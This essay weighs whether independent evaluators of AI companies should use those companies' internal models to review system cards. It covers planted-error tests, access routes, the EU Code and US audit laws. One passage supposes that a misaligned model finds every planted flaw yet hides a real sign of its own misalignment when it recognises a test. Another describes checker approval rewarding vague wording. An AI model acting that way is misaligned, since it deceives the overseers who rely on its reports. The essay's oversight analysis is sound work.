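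Relying on a model from the company under review extends that company's influence into work that used to be independent. If Anthropic refuses to share a document, it obstructs only the review of Anthropic, and the evaluator can tell readers that the document is missing. Withdrawing an assistant that the evaluator uses every day would slow its work on every company. If Anthropic instead supplied a slightly worse assistant, the evaluator might have no obvious interference to report.

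On the other hand, a model is easier to replace than a document. Several companies sell strong models, but only OpenAI has OpenAI's training records. If 60% of a review's work is suitable for AI help, then at the modest gaps estimated earlier, losing a model three months ahead of the public ones would lengthen a 60-day review to about 69 days. That delay is too small to give the company much power over the evaluator. If AI could do 95% of the work and progress had accelerated as forecast for early 2029, losing the model would lengthen the same review to 150 days, and the evaluator would have much more reason to avoid offending the company.

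### Training a model to find flaws in system cards

The LessWrong post behind the proposal also recommends that companies make scrutinising system cards a "target capability". A company could do this with reinforcement learning. Staff would insert flaws into thousands of old cards and reports, then train a model to find them, rewarding it for each flaw found and penalising it for false alarms. Because staff would know where the flaws were, a program could grade the model's answers.

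The objection is that a model trained this way would also help the company write cards that pass scrutiny. Suppose the checker had flagged a statement in the draft of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that none of the 16 surveyed employees thought the assessed model met the threshold. Staff could have gone back to the employee who had never answered. Or they could have written that "respondents did not generally believe" the model met it, which is harder to fault but tells the reader less. Either change would have resolved the flag, but only the first would have improved the evidence.

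The danger would be greater if the company used the checker's approval to train the model that drafts the cards. Training would then reinforce whatever got a card approved, including vagueness or leaving out awkward results.

I don't think this makes the proposal a bad one.

Companies will train their models to write and argue well anyway, so leaving out this kind of training would mainly leave outsiders with a worse checker. Outsiders should get the checker as soon as the company's staff do, and the company should publish the checker's main objections with its own responses, as OpenAI did with outside recommendations on gpt-oss. Readers could then see whether staff had fixed a problem or only reworded it.

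### Testing a model with planted errors

An evaluator can measure many of these weaknesses by planting errors in documents and counting how many a model finds. The evaluator might change a number in a table, delete an unfavourable result, or add a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support. Suppose an evaluator plants 50 flaws and gives the documents to both the company's model and a rival's. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

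| | Rival's model finds it | Rival's model misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's model finds it | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Company's model misses it | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Total | 36 | 14 | 50 |

Together the models find 30 + 36 − 27 = 39 flaws. If their errors were independent, they would overlap on about 50 × 0.6 × 0.72 = 21.6 flaws and together find about 44. Because they tend to miss the same flaws, 11 remain undiscovered instead of about 6.

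The overlap would be even more misleading on a real card, where nobody knows the total number of flaws. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. A reviewer who used this method here would multiply 30 by 36, divide by 27, and estimate that there were 40 flaws. Since the two searches found 39, the reviewer would think only one remained. But the method assumes that the searches are independent, and its estimate is too low when they tend to miss the same flaws.

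If the company in the same example ran its own model on the draft and fixed everything the model found, the published card would still have 20 flaws, all of which the model tends to miss. An outsider using the same model might find almost none of them and conclude that the card was excellent. The rival's model would find 9. The company's best model is therefore least useful to an outsider for checking a document that the company has already checked with it, although the outsider could still use it on questions that staff never asked.

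To test for favouritism, the evaluator could plant similar flaws in cards from two companies. If Claude found 30 of 50 in an Anthropic card and 35 of 50 in an OpenAI card, the gap could easily be chance. If it found 300 of 500 and 350 of 500, chance would be unlikely to explain it. The Anthropic cards might still be harder to check, so a rival's model should read both sets for comparison.

Evaluators would need to keep the planted flaws secret and replace them regularly, because a company that saw them in its logs could train on them. A good result also wouldn't rule out sabotage, since a misaligned model could find every planted flaw in the biology chapter and stay silent about one real sign of its own misalignment, especially if it recognised the test.

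### Other checks

A rival's model is the easiest additional check for a public card. Its maker has no interest in protecting the company under review but might want to make it look bad, so a person should verify what the model flags. Using the model on confidential records would require the company to let a competitor's system process them. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of models from five families reduced self-preference without eliminating it, and that the judges' accuracy contributed more to the reduction than their variety did. Adding a weak model just because it comes from another company is therefore unlikely to help much.

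Open-weight models reduce evaluators' dependence on the company further. An evaluator can run one on its own computers, where nobody else can read the questions, change the model or take it away. But open-weight models are weaker. Epoch AI estimates that they lag the best closed models by four months, and Nardo guesses that public models lag internal ones by three to six months. Together, these lags would put an evaluator using open weights seven to ten months behind the company's staff. Open-weight models can also inherit blind spots from closed ones if their developers trained them on closed models' outputs.

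Human spot checks can catch errors that all the models share, but random checks often miss rare flaws. In the earlier example of a card with 400 claims, the checker left 348 claims unflagged, six of them flawed. A reviewer who spent 50 hours checking 50 of those 348 at random would have about a 39% chance of finding no flaws. The reviewer would do better to spend those hours on the few claims that the company's conclusion depends on, and to read them before seeing the model's verdict.

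Keeping logs private would stop the company from following a review as it develops. The company could agree not to store an evaluator's requests, or to let only its security team open them, and only after an automatic filter had detected possible misuse. The evaluator would have to trust the company to comply, unless confidential computing enforced the agreement. The evaluator should also keep its own records and test the model every week on the same set of planted errors, since a sudden drop in the number it finds might reveal that the company had changed the model. These measures don't protect a leaked document well enough, so a reviewer should read it without AI help or give it only to a model running on the reviewer's own computer.

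## How could evaluators secure access, and on what terms?

An evaluator that wants to use a company's internal model as a tool has to persuade the company, offer it something in return, or get a government to require access. Nardo, who wrote *Model access for third-parties*, has since compared ten ways to secure access. None seemed great to Nardo, mostly because companies could easily go back on them.

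| Route | What it takes | Who could block it | How easily it could be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading company staff | Meetings and short memos | Leadership or the security team | Very easily, perhaps when one sympathetic employee leaves |
| A published access policy | Approval from the company's leadership | Leadership | Easily, but not in secret |
| A shared negotiator | A capable person, funding, and evaluators who agree to work together | Any company that won't negotiate | Easily, because each company can still end its own agreement |
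| Evaluators as quasi-employees | Vetting, company laptops and strict confidentiality agreements | The security team | Within a day, by cancelling someone's login |
| Models supplied for audits of rivals | Several companies agreeing at once | Any company whose refusal puts off the rest | Fairly easily, since one departure might lead to others |
| Computing capacity to trade | Perhaps $1 billion | The company, or a government that forbids sharing | With difficulty, because the company would lose the computing |
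| The same access for the public as for employees | A popular campaign and a new law | Companies and legislators | With difficulty once it is law |

### The routes compared

Persuading staff is the most practical place to start, because outsiders have usually gained special access through individual employees or small teams. Nardo suggests writing a two-page memo that a sympathetic employee can forward, and finding out early what worries the people who could veto the request.

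Ryan Greenblatt argues that those employees have a personal interest in companies sharing their models with outsiders. Only one company will be ahead when safety work matters most, so most people who now do such work at AI companies should expect to be outside that company. If companies are used to sharing their models by then, these people could still do useful work.

Informal persuasion requires a separate negotiation for each arrangement, and a delay of a few months could be nearly as bad as a refusal. Leaders might also assure sympathetic employees that access is coming and then never grant it.

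A published policy would explain who can apply for access and how the company decides, though it wouldn't oblige the company to lend anyone a model. Outsiders would notice if the company made the policy stricter. The policy might also cover new models by default, so that evaluators didn't have to start again with each one. Nardo worries most that companies would publish only a policy that looked impartial, which might be less generous than what they would otherwise do. A governance researcher could draft a template, but an unambitious one might lead companies to offer less than they would have without it.

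Evaluators could share a negotiator who knows each company's policy and whom to talk to, which would help small organisations most. But evaluators who already have friends inside a company might do better on their own, and anyone good enough to be the negotiator would probably be valuable elsewhere.

Greenblatt also proposed the quasi-employees, who would have no shares in the company but might have a company laptop, access to its buildings and Slack messages, and use of its internal models. Nardo compares them to bank regulators who work full-time in a bank's main office. METR's team at Anthropic is already close to this, except that it is unclear whether the team can use internal models as tools.

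This route avoids many security objections, but each person could probably work with only one company. Nardo guesses that outsiders could make up 5% of a company's workforce. At a company with 5,000 employees that would be 250 people, so for now the shortage of experienced evaluators limits numbers more than the 5% share does.

Senior employees of AI companies told Nardo they favoured having evaluators improve their security before asking for access. Nardo is sceptical because the obstacles keep changing. Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing for the importance of their software, and then the US government's June order made nationality matter. Better security wouldn't have helped an evaluator overcome either obstacle. Evaluators have other good reasons to improve their security, but doing so may not get them access to a model.

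Companies could also agree that each will supply METR with its best internal model for audits of the others. An evaluator could then check Anthropic's system card without relying on Claude. Nardo thinks companies might do this together but not alone. A company that went first would bear the risk of leaks alone, and its rivals might accuse it of sponsoring attacks on them. A conditional promise could avoid this problem. For example, Anthropic could pledge to supply its model once OpenAI and Google do the same. The arrangement would work best for public documents, which raise no confidentiality problem.

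AI companies badly need computing capacity, so evaluators who owned a data centre could rent it to a company on condition that the company shared its best internal models. Nardo considers this the hardest route to reverse, especially if the evaluators own the chips instead of relying on a contract that a supplier might break. But Nardo's illustrative price of $1 billion is about 14 times the $71 million that METR announced in August, so only a very rich funder could pay it.

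If a company wants help with a benchmark or a safety technique, an evaluator could ask for model access in return. That access could cover the evaluator's whole organisation, including projects the company didn't commission. Withholding finished safety research until the company agrees would be much riskier, because the company might decide to do without the research, and then nobody would benefit from it.

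The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo would go much further and require companies to give the public API access to any model that any of their employees can use. He wants to prevent companies from secretly using AI to build ever more capable AI, and to stop any one company from gaining too much power. The rule would appeal to reviewers because a company couldn't choose which critics get access to its models.

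But taken literally, the rule would stop staff from testing a model before its release, because they couldn't use it until everyone else could. An exception for safety testing would solve this, but a company might then describe months of ordinary research use as testing. The rule would also give criminals the model on the same day as evaluators. Nardo thinks the rule would probably be better than the present situation but much harder to achieve than access for evaluators.

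### Helping companies or checking them

Evaluators who ask for access can argue that their work helps the company or that it keeps the company in check. Nardo recommends making the first argument to company staff and the second to policymakers and the public.

The first has worked reasonably well for testing before release, according to Nardo. If METR finds a mistake in a draft risk report, Anthropic can correct it before publication, so Anthropic has a reason to want METR to work faster.

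But suppose another group with the same skills finds a similar mistake after publication and uses it to persuade a government to delay the model. The public may benefit more from this second review, but the company loses money. Companies that lend models to whoever is most useful to them will lend to the first group and not to the second. Nardo accepts that organisations trying to show that a company is reckless cannot get access this way.

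A friendly evaluator might get access for work the company likes, then use it for work the company doesn't like. Whether this is possible depends on the contract. OpenAI's sample clauses restrict how assessors use confidential information, so they would probably prevent it. The evaluator would also know that the company could end access over a sufficiently unwelcome report.

The second argument is that model access is part of holding powerful companies to account. It gives the public a reason not to let the companies choose their own reviewers, since they might pick people who are unwilling or unable to challenge them. Nardo also thinks this argument is more accurate than the first, because outsiders can do the most good through work that goes slightly against the companies' interests. Project Glasswing set a precedent by showing policymakers that a company can share a restricted model with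 selected organisations for a public purpose.

Companies can reply that sharing is too dangerous, and outsiders would find that hard to disprove. Governments may not want to help critics either, especially if the critics hope to slow AI development and the government doesn't. For a reviewer of system cards, though, accountability is the better public argument, because it justifies access even when the company would rather not be reviewed.

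### What the EU Code promises

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to giving evaluators a right to resources. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta isn't on the list.

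The chapter covers the most advanced models. Signatories have to get qualified outsiders to evaluate such a model before putting it on the market, unless it is no riskier than a model already judged safe or they can't find anyone suitable. They have to give these evaluators adequate access, information, time and "other resources". The Code suggests that "at least 20 business days is appropriate" for most evaluations. METR had half that for its tests of Claude Opus 5.5.

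Nardo argues that "resources" can reasonably cover using a model as well as studying it. The argument relies on a paraphrase in which the resources "include" computing, engineering support and staffing. The glossary by Samwald and colleagues defines "including" as a sign that a list is incomplete, but the official text has a closed list: "adequate compute budgets", "adequate staffing" and "adequate engineering budgets and support".

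Even so, the official text supports a case for giving evaluators AI help. The engineering support has to include checking results for software bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is, and AI is well suited to this. The Code also calls for interpretation in light of its purpose because AI is developing so quickly. An evaluator could argue that nobody can inspect thousands of long transcripts in 20 business days without AI help.

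But that argument only supports giving the evaluator adequate help, which a company could provide by lending engineers or paying for a public model. The provision on model access covers the model under evaluation, so it doesn't entitle an evaluator to a different, better model that staff use as an assistant. The Code also defines independent evaluators as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. An evaluator that couldn't do its work without the company's model might no longer qualify as independent.

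The Code gives evaluators some basis for claiming AI help, but very little for claiming access to the best internal model. These provisions give no rights to someone who only wants to review a published system card.

The Code's reporting rules may be more useful to evaluators. Each company must tell the EU's AI Office what access and resources it gave its own evaluation teams. It must also report what it gave outside evaluators, or have them report this directly. If staff used an internal model to read transcripts while outsiders had only a weaker public one, the AI Office could ask why. A company may also rely on an evaluator's assurance that it has enough staff. An evaluator that considered the job impossible without AI help could refuse to give that assurance.

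Once a model is on the market, signatories also promise to give some outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale and the version with the fewest safeguards. They have to publish their criteria for choosing these evaluators. They can't retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not endangering the public, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. These terms cover evaluators testing a model rather than using it to help with their work, and they don't apply to models that only staff can use, but evaluators could copy them into a private agreement.

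### American laws and the White House accord

In July 2026, Illinois SB 315 was the only US AI law that required outside audits, according to DLA Piper (2026). From 2028, the law will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor will examine whether the company complies with the Act and has adequate internal controls for doing so (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), which is narrower than judging whether the company's models are safe.

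Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the auditor's right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents that the Illinois Act requires companies to publish. The auditor has to follow reasonable security rules, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Neither firm mentions AI tools. An auditor might argue that it can't read all the materials without a model, but it would be hard to argue that the model itself is one of the materials.

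An auditor could gain more from the right to unredacted documents than from a better model, but the public may not benefit as much. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted audit report, although the company must keep a copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, nor California's earlier one requires independent audits. New York's law therefore doesn't create an auditor to whom companies would have to give access.

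In September, California passed two further laws, both about auditors. SB 813 requires a state agency to set up a system by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in AI risk. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no company has to hire one, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the system voluntary. The law gives these organisations no right to use or study a model.

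SB 813 requires applicants to list the "technologies" they propose to use, which presumably covers an AI assistant. Like the EU Code, it requires them to have no operational dependence on the companies they assess. It also directs the agency to consider cybersecurity lapses when deciding whether to suspend an organisation, so an evaluator could lose its official status if its login for a borrowed model were stolen.

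The other law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors will be able to conduct the audits the law covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors can't take on an audit if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Quasi-employees who spend all year inside a company might have difficulty meeting this rule, even if someone else pays them. CalMatters' summary doesn't cover model access or AI tools.

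Federal proposals such as the draft "Great American AI Act" have put independent audits under consideration, according to DLA Piper. The Associated Press reports that the accord six technology companies signed at the White House in September provides for an external auditor but is voluntary. An auditor therefore can't use it to insist on access that a company refuses.

American lawmakers have paid more attention to auditors' independence than to their tools, which could cause problems for an evaluator that accepts a free model. SB 315 allows no financial interest between auditor and developer beyond payment for the audit. Large amounts of free computing for an auditor's other work might count as such an interest, so an evaluator should get legal advice before accepting it.

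### Which evaluators come first, and who pays?

Nardo leaves open whether sharing with three to five organisations would provide most of the benefit, or whether the benefit of adding each organisation declines slowly enough to justify sharing with dozens.

Companies would do better to start with a short list of evaluators for reviewing system cards and risk reports. METR and SecureBio are obvious candidates, since METR has to read a lot of confidential material and public models may refuse to discuss SecureBio's subject.

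Starting with organisations that companies already trust would leave out the companies' harshest critics. If a company had five places, it could reserve two for reviewers it doesn't choose. It would publish its security requirements, and an outside panel would select from the applicants who met them. A critic could use the model to review public documents without getting the company's confidential files, which would make the arrangement easier for the company to accept.

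Computing can be expensive. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in API credits, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. OpenAI provided the credits free, for a model in the same family as one that took part in the attack. METR could probably have paid for them itself, but many smaller evaluators couldn't.

Free credits are the simplest solution for a small evaluator, but they make it dependent on the company that provides them. Philanthropists could avoid this by paying the evaluator's running costs. Funders who expect computing to get more expensive could invest in it now, so that their money grows as costs rise. Companies could pay into a common fund and let an independent body divide the credits, so that no company would know which evaluator it was supporting.

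Money may not be enough to secure access if computing power is scarce. A company could use the same chips to train its next model, run experiments or serve government customers. An evaluator that pays only the running cost will be the company's least profitable customer, so the agreement should reserve some capacity as well as set a price.

### What to do with public models meanwhile

Most of Nardo's suggestions for coping without internal models involve large sacrifices. Outsiders could keep using public models, concentrate on work where AI helps less, recruit more people or join the AI companies. Nardo thinks joining a company is probably the best of these, but regrets that people who join lose neutrality and some of their freedom to speak. Joining would be an especially poor choice for a reviewer whose work depends on independence.

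Reviewers are in a better position than most of the people Nardo has in mind. If the gap is as modest as estimated earlier, a team could make up for a three-month delay by hiring one or two more people. Nardo points out that hiring couldn't make up for a fivefold gap, but reviewers don't seem to face one yet.

Reviewers can also get more out of the public models. A good scaffold for long documents would help now and would still be useful later with a borrowed model. Reviewers could share test documents that contain planted flaws, so that each organisation doesn't have to make its own. Those who want a specialised checker could use a common format to publish the flaws they find, so that someone has enough examples to train an open-weight model as the checker.

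Recording what goes wrong would also help. Suppose a reviewer logs every refusal and mistake for three months and finds that they lost 40 hours of work to a biology filter and 10 to the model's ordinary mistakes. The reviewer should then ask the company to lift the filter on the public model, which is a much smaller request than access to an unreleased one. If the mistakes wasted far more time than the refusals, the reviewer has evidence that a better model might help.

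### The terms of an agreement

An evaluator that does get an offer should settle the details in writing. The numbers below are only a starting point for negotiation.

| Term | Suggested starting point |
|---|---|
| Model and scaffold | Whatever the company's own risk assessment staff use, including the supporting software |
| Starting date | Within two weeks of those staff getting the model |
| Permitted work | Any safety review or research, including reviews of other companies |
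| Safeguards | On by default, with exceptions for named people; the evaluator can always see when a safeguard has changed or blocked an answer |
| Quota | Enough for normal work, with a decision on requests for more within two working days |
| Privacy | The company doesn't train on queries or use them to follow a review, and its security team reads them only after a filter detects possible misuse |
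| Publication | No company approval; narrow redactions within 30 business days |
| Withdrawal or changes | 90 days' notice, except in a security emergency |

The first term refers to risk assessment staff because people could easily disagree about which model is a company's "best". A company might have one model that is best at coding, another that costs too much to run and a third that is still in training. Its risk assessors do similar work to the evaluator, so the tools they use are a fair standard for the evaluator's access. Shortening a three-month lag to two weeks would remove about 85% of the delay and still give the company time to find early security problems.

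Without the term on permitted work, an evaluator might be able to use the model only on the company's own documents, where the evaluator has the most reason to worry about bias. The company may object that allowing other work subsidises research it doesn't control, but it could limit the quota for that work instead of banning it.

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack would have needed 400 days to use the same amount of credits under a cap of $1,000 a day, so someone at the company has to be able to raise the quota quickly. That person shouldn't be on the team whose work is under review.

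Under the EU Code, signatories can't store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside evaluators' test runs without permission. An access agreement could apply the same rule to evaluators' use of an AI assistant lent by the company, with an exception for suspected misuse. The company would probably insist on that exception, because it would have little chance of noticing a stolen login without it.

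Evaluators' freedom to publish should include the freedom to describe their access. Some commenters on *Model access for third-parties* thought evaluators might reasonably keep special access secret, because announcing it would attract hackers and lead other groups to pester the company for the same treatment. Others replied that a company can easily turn down a few extra requests, and that evaluators should stay free to complain publicly about inadequate access. A METR researcher guessed that METR would normally describe its access in its report on a model, but would tell the government sooner if poor access left it unable to rule out an imminent catastrophe.

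A compromise would let the evaluator disclose which model it used, for what work and with which safeguards, but withhold users' names and technical details of the login system. If the company hasn't announced the model, the evaluator could delay disclosure until the announcement or for 90 days, whichever is sooner. Readers of a review could then judge whether the evaluator had depended on the company it was reviewing.

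METR's longest review so far took about 77 days, so 90 days' notice before access ends would let an evaluator finish almost any review it had already started. The same notice should apply if the company wants to replace the model with a weaker one. No contract can prevent a government order like the one in June, so the agreement should also let the evaluator keep its notes, prompts and results if access ends suddenly.
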